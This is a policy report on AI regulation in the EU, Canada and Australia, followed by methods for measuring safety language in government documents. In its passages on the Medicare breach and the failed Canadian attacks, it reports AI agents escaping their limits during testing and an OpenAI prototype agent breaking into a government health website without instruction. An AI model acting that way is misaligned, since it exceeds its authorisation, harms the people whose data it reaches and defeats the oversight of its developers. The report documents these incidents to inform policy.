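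Most of the right's abstentions in June came from members who wanted more simplification, rather than from members defending the Act. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain because the deal did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and the Sovereign Nations group agreed, and so did the liberals, who voted for the deal anyway. The Patriots tried to have it rejected and lost by 468 to 135. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, the ECR Group accused the EPP and the liberals of talking about deregulation without voting for enough of it.

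The Greens and the Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, though both welcomed the ban on nudification. Three-quarters of the Greens who took part in the vote supported the deal, while three-quarters of the Left opposed it. Some Greens may have thought the ban was worth the delay, or that they had no chance of stopping the delay.

Nationality also affected how members voted. Of the 73 French members who voted in June, 57 abstained, including far-right members and many liberals and Socialists, whose counterparts from other countries mostly supported the deal. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, therefore called the vote less consensual than it looked. That is a fair description of the vote on the final text, but few members in any group except the Left voted to keep the original dates, and the groups mainly disagreed about how much further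 to go.

Ministers from the member states adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting on employment, health and consumer affairs, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

### What happened to the frontier rules

The duties on general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus. They did not depend on the missing standards, because the Commission used a voluntary code of practice to explain them. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

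The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the last of these. They agree to examine four dangers in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model (usually with help from outside evaluators), and send the AI Office a report before release. It must also report serious incidents within days. These requirements are more detailed versions of the promises companies made at Seoul, and a regulator reads the results.

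Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

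The omnibus changed this arrangement only by removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have only limited legal effect and do not prove that a company has complied. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The change slightly weakens the code but does not alter any duty in the Act.

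Legislators also expanded the AI Office's role, so it now supervises many AI products as well as the models behind them if the same company or corporate group makes both. It can inspect premises and fine companies over those products, and the Commission must give it enough permanent expert staff. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Negotiators had left that date unchanged in their May deal, as Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) noted at the time. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

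These rules have weaknesses. A developer chooses its own threshold for unacceptable risk and doesn't need permission to release a model. The Act mainly concerns models that companies sell or supply in the EU, so it gives much less protection against a dangerous model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratory. That matters because, in the incidents of summer 2026, agents escaped their limits during testing.

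Even so, the EU had imposed the kind of duties that Jonathan Reynolds said could make Britain lose access to frontier models, and most leading developers signed the code and kept selling in the EU. This is decent evidence against his argument, though the EU has more than six times Britain's population and is much harder for a company to leave. Meta has withheld some models from European users, but it blamed general regulatory uncertainty, including over personal data, more than these duties.

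The EU demoted AI safety in the broad sense that Britain's government used in 2023, which includes bias and everyday harms. It delayed and narrowed the high-risk rules and abandoned the liability directive. But the frontier rules survived. The EU had more law in force on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in December 2026 than when Draghi published his report, and its regulator had new powers to apply that law. Ministers in London made a similar choice when they took bias out of the AI Security Institute's work and kept its research on severe risks. People whom an ordinary AI system might treat unfairly lost the most in both places.

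## Canada and Australia: mandatory AI rules dropped

Canada and Australia both planned AI laws that resembled the EU's, but neither passed one. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the next government did not bring it back. Australia's Labor government set aside its proposal in December 2025, before publishing a bill. Eleven months later, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, the Labor government promised a narrower law for frontier developers.

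### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was otherwise about privacy. The act would have required a company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to injure people, would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

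The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. It also came five months before ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, proposed amendments in November 2023 to deal with both problems. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources studied these closely for its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which noted that Canada had based its list of high-impact uses on human rights law, with a focus on discrimination. Canada's proposed duties for general-purpose models covered data, foreseeable harms, tests of whether safeguards worked, and human oversight. They would have applied to every such model, while the EU kept its strictest duties for models with systemic risk.

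AIDA was therefore mainly about everyday harms, but it would also have put legal duties on the companies that build frontier models.

### How the bill died

AIDA had serious weaknesses. Ministers had consulted the public very little before introducing it, and the official enforcing it would have worked in the department that promoted the AI industry. Conservative MPs, the main opposition, wanted the government to separate AIDA from the privacy bill and rewrite it. The New Democrats, to the Liberals' left, also wanted Parliament to consider the two separately.

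The Conservatives objected to a particular draft, which does not mean they agreed that Canada needed no law. But asking for a rewrite did not require them to say how strict the new version should be, and they did not offer a comparable bill of their own. Their objections are therefore poor evidence of whether they wanted tougher or weaker rules.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation, and the governor general, on his advice, ended the parliamentary session. Every unfinished government bill lapsed, including C-27, which was still in a Commons committee two and a half years after it was introduced. Without a majority, the Liberals had needed another party's help to move it forward, and a dispute over government documents had blocked most Commons business the previous autumn.

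Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a contested and badly prepared bill, ran out of time in January 2025 without any party agreeing to drop it. A new Liberal government could then have reintroduced it but did not, which was a clearer decision to abandon it.

### Carney, Solomon and the Canadian institute

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, won an election in April and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first major speech, in June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. He still wanted some rules to protect people's data and privacy.

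A year later, Solomon was still mainly promoting AI adoption. In an interview with Nichols (2026), *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, he called AI a foundational technology and argued that Canada needed digital services under its own control.

The government kept the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's ministers had launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs government projects with the National Research Council, and works with its counterparts in other countries. It has a much smaller budget than Britain's institute and no legal power to demand a model for testing. AIDA would not have changed that, because the bill gave enforcement powers to the minister.

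### Australia's ten guardrails

In January 2024 Australia's Labor government, led by Anthony Albanese, reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. That September Ed Husic, the industry minister, published the proposals paper, which called existing regulation "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Officials pointed out that Australia had special rules for developing gene and nuclear technologies but very few for developing AI.

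The paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The law firm MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* lists most of them. Companies would have had to:

- make somebody accountable for compliance, and manage risks
- control the quality and security of data
- test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards
- make sure that people could oversee a system and intervene
- tell users about AI-made decisions and content, and let those affected challenge the results
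- share information with other companies in the supply chain
- keep records, and assess whether they had met the guardrails.

Officials preferred to define "high-risk" by principles, including the danger to people's rights, health and legal position, and how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decided whether a job applicant was suitable would count, for example, but software that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Officials also proposed to cover every general-purpose model, using a definition adapted from AIDA, because nobody could foresee every use of such models.

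Husic offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. The government could amend the laws for each sector, pass a framework law with common definitions and amend existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The consultation ran for only a month, until 4 October 2024, according to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024). In November a Senate committee with a Labor chair recommended the single Act.

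Officials had argued that Australia should stay in line with other countries because foreign companies built most of the best models. They cited AIDA and the AI bill that Keir Starmer's government was planning as signs that countries were moving towards regulation. By the end of 2025 Canada's bill had lapsed and Britain had postponed its own, so this argument for the guardrails was much weaker.

### The National AI Plan

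Labor won a larger majority in May 2025, and Husic lost his cabinet post soon afterwards. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until ministers had worked out where existing laws fell short. Husic continued to call for an AI Act from the backbench.

His successor, Tim Ayres, published the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the ten guardrails. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which had earlier called existing regulation unfit for purpose, wanted to build on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors, and businesses would get voluntary guidance recommending six practices. Ministers said they would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved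 necessary.

The department had some evidence for this approach from a Treasury review, which had found that consumer law protected people who bought AI products as well as it protected other customers. The government also planned further work on privacy, medical software and "nudify" apps, and it refused to let AI companies mine copyrighted work without permission. But consumer law mostly helps people after something has gone wrong. The approach did not answer the main argument of 2024, that Australia had few rules for the companies that develop AI and that some harms need to be prevented before a product reaches anyone.

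Ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, a week before the plan. It would study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people. It would test models, advise regulators and work with institutes abroad, but it could not compel developers to do anything. The institute started slowly. Fraser (2026) noted in July that the government had only recently appointed the institute's general manager.

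In April 2026 the Australian Government responded to the Senate committee that had asked for an AI Act. In its response, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government promised to keep reviewing and adapting existing laws, and to give Australians the confidence to adopt AI.

### What the Australian opposition wanted

When the Australian government announced the institute, the main opposition, the conservative Coalition, complained of "mixed messages", according to *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. That complaint is consistent with wanting either more safety or less.

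The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, took a clearer position in July 2026, after Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department and promised legal standards for large data centres. Taylor objected that the office would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder adoption, SBS reported. The Greens senator David Shoebridge, by contrast, complained that the office had no statutory powers, and he wanted an independent AI regulator, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*.

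Taylor was talking about an office and data centres, not the guardrails, but he evidently wanted lighter rules than Labor did. The Coalition could not have saved or stopped the guardrails by itself, because after the 2025 election Labor controlled the lower house and had a Senate majority with the Greens. Albanese's ministers chose to drop the guardrails, whereas AIDA had been stuck in a parliament that the Liberals did not control.

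### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website connected to Australia's public health insurance. Lexie White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* (IAPP) called it the first publicly disclosed case of an agent getting into a government website without human instruction. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the model was a prototype still in training and that it reached a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

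Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks later and ordered a review. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but called the delay "completely unacceptable". White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

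On 10 November Albanese promised a law requiring frontier AI companies operating in Australia to accept independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presented the measures as the government's response to the breach.

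That seems right, although Labor had already begun to return to legislation. In July the Prime Minister of Australia promised a law early in 2027, but the detailed rules in *AI in Australia's interests* were about data centres' use of electricity and water. Later that month ministers promised a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*. The November announcement added the frontier duties to the planned standards law, as Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* explains.

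The 2026 plan covers far fewer companies than the guardrails did and would do little for a job applicant rejected by an algorithm, but it fits the June breach better. The guardrails concentrated on products that companies deploy, and none of the ten required companies to report incidents. The new plan covers development, and it would require a company to tell the government what had happened without waiting twelve weeks.

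None of this was law by early December. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but one of them was only to consider mandatory incident reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese's own promise of mandatory reporting went further.

### Failed attacks in Canada

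AI agents also tried to get into a Canadian government website but failed. At the end of September, the research firm Transluce reported that agents had targeted Library and Archives Canada. The attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June, according to Baystreet.ca's *A.I. Agent Tried To Hack Canadian Government Site*. Canada's security agency had "no indication" of a breach (Nichols, 2026, *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*). Transluce thought the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*.

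These attempts cannot explain the change in Solomon's language, which had begun earlier. On 16 September he promised a technology regulator "with teeth", the Canada Digital Safety Commission (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). Six days later he said he had talked to other governments about setting up an international AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney had already raised the idea with other leaders. Other agents had escaped their limits that summer, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face, and were a more likely influence than attempts the public had not yet heard about.

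In November Canada signed the Paris Call, and Solomon spoke of his concerns about frontier AI. He said the government's first priority was the safety of Canadians, including "our kids, ourselves, our privacy, and our data" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). This suggests he was thinking more about protecting users than testing models before release, though a strong digital regulator could eventually do both.

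Later that month attackers got into Canadian government systems, including a website for export permits, and Carney said they had compromised some data. The Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* attributes the attack to people using AI tools, which makes it a case of misuse, unlike the Medicare breach, in which an agent acted without instructions.

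Canada fits the pattern of keeping an institute but abandoning a law better than Australia does. Carney's government kept a modest research institute, did not revive AIDA and had not proposed comparable duties for frontier developers by early December 2026. Australia fitted the pattern for less than a year, and its institute was new when ministers gave up the guardrails. If Parliament passes the law Albanese has promised, Australia will have given up broad rules for high-risk AI but adopted binding rules for frontier companies.

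## Measuring safety language in government documents

Claims that governments stopped talking about AI safety usually rest on quotations. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on a draft of the 2025 Paris summit's statement, found that the draft "barely mentions AI risks". Quotations are weak evidence of a change because most governments praised growth and safety in the same document, so critics and ministers can each quote a sentence that supports their view. Showing that safety became less prominent requires a measure that other people can repeat.

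### Counting words

Long documents contain more of every common word than short ones, so a fair comparison uses a rate, normally the number of uses per 1,000 words:

rate = 1,000 × (uses of the word ÷ total words in the document)

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, Clifford's growth strategy of January 2025, has about 8,200 words, including the minister's foreword. "Safety" appears 14 times, or 1.7 times per 1,000 words, and "growth" appears 19 times, or 2.3 times per 1,000 words. The plan looks fairly balanced by this measure.

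Five of the 14 uses of "safety" are in names: "AI Safety Institute" three times, "safety institute" once, and the name of a grants programme once. Three uses of "growth" are also in names, such as "AI Growth Zones". Excluding these, "safety" appears nine times and "growth" 16 times, or rates of 1.1 and 2.0.

None of the nine remaining uses of "safety" refers to a danger. Two are in praise of Britain's record, three are about research or researchers, two are about who will shape future AI, one is in a heading, and one is about how safety can drive innovation and growth.

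Leaving out names can understate a government's interest in safety, since one that keeps mentioning its safety institute is paying some attention to the subject. A search for "safety" also misses abbreviations, including all six uses of "AISI" in the plan. It is probably best to publish the count both with and without names.

A longer word list, with terms such as "harm", "misuse" and "risk", would find passages about danger that don't use the word "safety", but it would also find many unrelated passages. "Risk" appears nine times in the plan, and at most two of those uses refer to harm that AI products might do. The others include the risk of Britain falling behind, the risks of underinvesting, and the "risk tolerance" that Clifford wanted in a new regulator. Counting every use of "risk" as safety language would misclassify his argument for investing faster as a warning about AI.

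Some researchers also weight words by how rare they are. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared the AI strategies of six Gulf countries. They multiplied each term's frequency in a document by the number of documents divided by the number that contain the term. A word found in only one of the six strategies gets a weight of six, while a word found in all of them gets a weight of one. This method is good for finding what is distinctive about a strategy, but it is a bad way to measure whether a government has demoted safety, because a country's score for the word "safety" would rise if other governments stopped using it, even if the country's own strategy had not changed.

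### Counting recommendations

Word counts give a passing remark the same weight as a request for money. Counting recommendations makes more sense for a document like the Action Plan, because each one is a proposed government action.

"Safety" appears in three of the 50 recommendations:

- Recommendation 20 is about recruiting elite researchers. It mentions the AI Safety Institute as an example of successful recruitment and as one place where the recruits might work.
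- Recommendation 23 asks the government to support the institute's research and clarify how it will regulate frontier models.
- Recommendation 29 would expand a programme of safety grants, but its stated purpose is to "increase trust and adoption".

Only recommendation 23 is mainly about the institute's work. By this measure safety makes up 2% of the plan, although the word "safety" appears about three-quarters as often as "growth".

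The exact figure depends on the coding rule. A broader rule might include any recommendation that could reduce harm from AI or its infrastructure. That would add recommendations 5 (the security and sustainability of data centres), 25 (regulators' AI skills), 26 (guidance to regulators on safe innovation) and 29, bringing the total to five out of 50, or 10%, which is still small.

Counting recommendations gives large and small ones equal weight. A twentyfold expansion of public computing counts as one, and so does appointing "AI Sector Champions". A person also has to decide what each recommendation is for, because a search for the word "growth" would find only six of them in a plan that is almost entirely about growth.

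The 2% and 10% figures can't show that safety was demoted without an earlier figure to compare them with. The obvious source for one is the Conservatives' 2021 national AI strategy.

### The four summit declarations

The AI summits are better for comparison over time because governments issued a declaration at each one. The counts below use the UK government's text for Bletchley, the Australian government's copy of the leaders' declaration for Seoul, the text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Word totals are approximate and exclude the lists of signatories. Each cell shows the number of uses, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets.

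| Declaration | Words | "Safety" | "Safety", without names | "Risk" | "Growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 11 (9.7) | 18 (15.9) | 2 (1.8) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 680 | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.9) | 4 (5.9) | 0 (0) |
| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 4 (5.0) | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.3) |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 915 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (2.2) |

The decline is too large for a counting error to explain. Transformer's criticism of the Paris draft also applies to the final statement. By the New Delhi summit, "safety" and "risk" had both disappeared.

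The word "growth" was rare in all four texts, so it did not replace the safety terms. Measuring the growth agenda by that word alone would therefore show no change. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills and shared platforms, and its most striking word is probably "voluntary", which appears ten times.

The table also shows that names containing "safety" can distort the count. Counting every use of the word puts Seoul slightly ahead of Bletchley, but half of Seoul's uses are in the names of institutes, a previous summit and other documents. Without them, Seoul's rate is well below Bletchley's.

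The day after the leaders' declaration in Seoul, however, ministers there issued a separate statement that described severe risks in detail. A researcher who counted only the declaration would miss that statement and could wrongly conclude that governments in Seoul cared much less about those risks.

Substitute words are harder to deal with. The Embassy of India, Belgrade text covers this subject under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". "Secure" and "security" appear four times in the declaration, and "trust" and related words five times. Adding them to the list gives New Delhi nine uses, or 9.8 per 1,000 words, close to Bletchley's rate for "safety" alone. But the same longer list, which also includes "safe", gives Bletchley 19 uses, or 16.7 per 1,000 words, although one of the 19 is in the phrase "food security".

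Whether replacing "safety" with "security" gives safety lower priority depends on what "security" means. "Security" in the new name of Britain's institute covers weapons and cyberattacks. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "security in AI systems" without naming a threat.

"Safe" can also be a selling point. The word appears five times in the Action Plan, always next to adoption, development or innovation, as in "Safe, effective and swift AI adoption". This use can be sincere, since people avoid products they think are dangerous, but it treats safety mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. A simple word count can't distinguish this use from a warning.

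Translation makes all of these problems worse. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* can each mean either "safety" or "security", so even the renaming of Britain's institute would be hard to explain in those languages. Albous and colleagues had professionals translate Arabic documents into English and back again to check the meaning, and compiled a bilingual glossary of important AI terms. That works for six strategies but would be expensive for thousands of speeches.

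Typing errors can distort counts of safety language. In the Australian government's copy of the Seoul declaration, "AI" is often typed with a lower-case L instead of a capital I. The two letters look the same on many screens, but a search of the leaders' text for "AI safety" finds only one of the phrase's seven uses.

### Judging what a passage means

Coding by hand avoids many of these problems. Researchers write a codebook that defines "frames", or ways of presenting an issue, such as "AI as a danger that government must control" and "AI as an opportunity that government must seize". Coders then read each passage and decide which frames it contains.

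In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) used this method to code 14 AI strategies, from 13 African countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. They separated "proximate" safety, which covers present problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers longer-term dangers such as concentrated power and advanced systems with harmful goals. All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's put a high emphasis on safety, and six put a low emphasis on it. Structural safety was largely absent, which a count of the word "safety" would not have shown.

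Their results also show why researchers should compare documents of the same type. Ethiopia's strategy scored "medium-high" for safety, but its speeches and press releases scored "low". A study that compared the strategy with a later speech would have found a large drop in the priority given to safety, even if the government's priorities had not changed.

Hand-coding depends on judgement, so researchers normally have at least two people code the same passages separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose each coder marks 5% of passages as mentioning loss of control. If they chose those passages at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would leave most passages unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

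kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance. In the example, 90% agreement would give a kappa of roughly zero. Most government documents rarely mention severe risks, so percentage agreement alone is very weak evidence that coders identified those mentions reliably.

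A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without needing a codebook. The researcher then names each group. In a large collection, this can reveal themes that nobody thought to look for. But the program might also put "safety", "trust" and "adoption" in one group because ministers often use them together, which would hide the distinction between safety and growth that matters here. Iluobe and Selvan considered topic models but decided that their documents were too few and too varied in length, type and language to give stable results.

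Researchers can now also have a large language model apply a codebook to far more text than people could read. Human coders still need to check a sample, as they did fairly carefully in the largest recent study of what politicians say about AI.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studies how parties talk about AI's effects on work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for a broad list of terms in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might be relevant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified these in their original languages and identified 5,317 that connected AI to work, about one in every 285 speeches collected.

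The model recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. A speech could contain both views and up to two responses. The responses divided as follows:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Enablement and investment, such as funding infrastructure or helping firms adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction, such as limits on surveillance at work | 21.8% |
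| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support | 2.3% |

Politicians were about two and a half times as likely to propose promoting AI as restricting it, but party families differed a lot. The study estimated these differences with a statistical model that accounted for the year and gave each country and each party its own baseline.

Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat to work, and fewer than one in three presented it as an opportunity. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right spoke of opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and of threat in around a third. Social democrats mentioned the two about equally often. Greens leaned towards threat, but less strongly than the radical left.

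The responses followed a similar pattern. The radical left most often favored regulation, Greens were split evenly between regulation and enablement, and every other party family, including social democrats, preferred enablement. Social democrats who spoke of a threat generally wanted rules, while those who spoke of an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

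Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and favour investment, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. Opposition parties tended more to describe AI as a threat and favour regulation. These differences were smaller than those between party families, and they don't prove that entering government changes a party's position.

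#### How reliable was the coding?

The lead human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. Kappa was 0.947, which is very high. The coder agreed on 96.9% of the speeches the model marked as relevant (the model's precision), and the model found 95.7% of the speeches the coder marked as relevant (its recall).

For the frames, the study reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

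F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.893 on threat and opportunity and 0.878 on responses. A second person then coded 190 speeches the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. On these speeches, kappa for relevance fell to 0.679 and the score for responses fell to 0.828, but the score for threat and opportunity hardly changed.

These are good results, but the frame scores cover only speeches that the human and the model both marked as relevant, so they leave out mistakes made at the first stage. The model did not receive the speaker's party or the study's hypotheses, but a speech often makes the party obvious. The scores also pool all the categories, so they could hide poor performance on a rare one.

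#### What it means for AI safety

The study covers speeches about work rather than frontier safety, so a speech demanding tests for biological weapons would count only if it also discussed jobs or workplaces. Even the speeches about regulation were mostly about other subjects. When Chueri and Törnberg grouped them by subject, the largest group, at 36.1%, was about copyright and protecting creative work and the media. The study therefore cannot show whether politicians talked less about losing control of AI.

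It also covers only debates in the main chamber of each lower house, so it leaves out Britain's House of Lords, which held some of the most detailed debates on superintelligence and the lack of a frontier AI law.

Even so, it is strong evidence that left and right disagree about what AI will do to workers and whether governments should restrain it. A report that looked only at governments would miss most of this disagreement, because the party families that usually lead them, including social democrats, conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats, all favoured enablement on balance. The strongest opposition came from the radical left, which seldom leads a government. The European Parliament's March 2026 vote on delaying parts of the AI Act followed a similar pattern.

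### What 74 national strategies have in common

Governments' AI strategies are closer to policy than speeches are. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published an AI strategy. They coded 74 strategies from 2017 to 2025 that were publicly available in English, including updated versions, plus three regional ones. They built their codebook from the documents, recorded whether each goal, approach or principle was present, and kept the text supporting each decision.

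Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights were a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin concluded that governments had converged on economic competitiveness, research and the language of ethics, but often left out the commitments that would give that language substance.

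This is good evidence that national strategies resemble one another, but weaker evidence that they became more alike over time. The study charts how many strategies contained each item in each year, but governments published 18 of the 74 strategies in 2019 and only three in 2017, so common items were bound to peak in 2019. Percentages would not have helped much, since a single strategy from 2017 would change that year's figure by 33 percentage points. The study acknowledges both problems.

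The codebook is a bigger limitation for measuring AI safety. It always groups safety with something else, in categories such as "Ensure Safety and Security" or "Safe and Responsible AI". The study records only presence or absence, so a strategy with one sentence on safety scores the same as one with a whole chapter. A government could delete nearly everything it had written about loss of control without changing its score. The study also doesn't record which party was in power, so it can't show whether left-wing and right-wing governments converged.

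### What a decisive study would need

To settle the question, a study would need to compare documents of the same type from the same countries in different years. It would include countries where the governing party changed, such as Britain, and countries where it did not, such as Canada. Without the second group, researchers could easily mistake a worldwide change for the effect of an election. The study would also need opposition manifestos and speeches, because agreement between governments is weak evidence of agreement between parties.

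The codebook would have to separate severe risks from everyday harms, and distinguish between cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It should also record the kind of statement made in each passage. A minister may warn about a risk, promise money, promise a law, or mention safety only as a reason to trust AI, and these statements differ much more in meaning than in wording.

At least two people who read the original language should code a sample of every type of document, with names and dates removed where possible. They should report their agreement (kappa) for each category, especially the rare ones. A language model could code the remaining documents if it matched their coding on both the rare and the common categories.

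The dates a study covers matter as much as its method. Chueri and Törnberg stopped collecting speeches in April 2026, and the latest strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's study are from 2025, so neither study covers the escaped AI agents of summer 2026 or the warnings that followed from Andy Burnham and other leaders. A study that ended in spring 2026 might find a steady decline in safety language, while one that ran to December could find a decline followed by a recovery.

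If warnings about severe risks fell by similar amounts in matched documents from governments of different party families, that would be good evidence that the parties were converging. If the warnings fell mainly when the right took office, the change would look partisan, even if every government still used the word "safety".

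## Why governments of different parties moved the same way

Weak economic growth is probably the best explanation for why these governments put AI growth first, and voters' lack of interest explains why dropping safety laws did them so little political harm. Pressure from the Trump administration and lobbying by technology companies also mattered, but neither fits the timing and results in every case.

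| Case | Governing party family | Words | Institutions | Law | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain under Sunak, to July 2024 | Conservative | Strong warnings from mid-2023 | AISI founded | None | Labour wanted binding rules |
| Britain under Starmer, to July 2026 | Centre-left | Growth first, severe risks less prominent | AISI grew, without bias in its remit | Promised frontier bill never published | Conservatives mostly content without a law |
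| Britain under Burnham, from July 2026 | Centre-left | Strong warnings again | AI minister in cabinet | Testing law rejected, inspection clause proposed | Conservative leader wary of overregulation |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Conservative, centrist and Hindu nationalist hosts | Severe risks faded after Seoul | Network of institutes continued | None | Not applicable |
| European Union | Centre-right, centre-left and liberals together | Competitiveness and simplification | AI Office gained powers | High-risk rules delayed and narrowed, frontier duties kept | Right wanted more cuts, the Left opposed the delay |
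| Canada | Liberal | Adoption first, more concern in late 2026 | Small institute kept | AIDA lapsed and nobody revived it | Conservatives wanted a rewrite |
| Australia | Centre-left | Faith in existing law until the Medicare breach | Institute founded | Guardrails dropped, frontier law promised | Coalition wanted less bureaucracy |

The three national governments that gave up planned laws all came from the centre-left or the liberal centre. Evidence that the right moved the same way comes mainly from the European Parliament, the summits and opposition parties, so the cases are weaker evidence about the effect of party than their number suggests.

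### Weak growth and tight budgets

Governments turned to growth before Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and loosened rules outside AI as well, as they would have if a weak economy drove the change. Peter Kyle commissioned Britain's Action Plan in July 2024, and Mario Draghi delivered his report on European competitiveness that September. The EU later cut corporate sustainability rules as well as AI rules.

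Critch and Luke, who research productivity at the University of Manchester, write in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that Keir Starmer's government in Britain loosened planning rules, told regulators to support growth and forced out the chair of the competition authority. They see this as a return to Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy, which treated AI as a source of growth, and describe the governments of Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak as more cautious.

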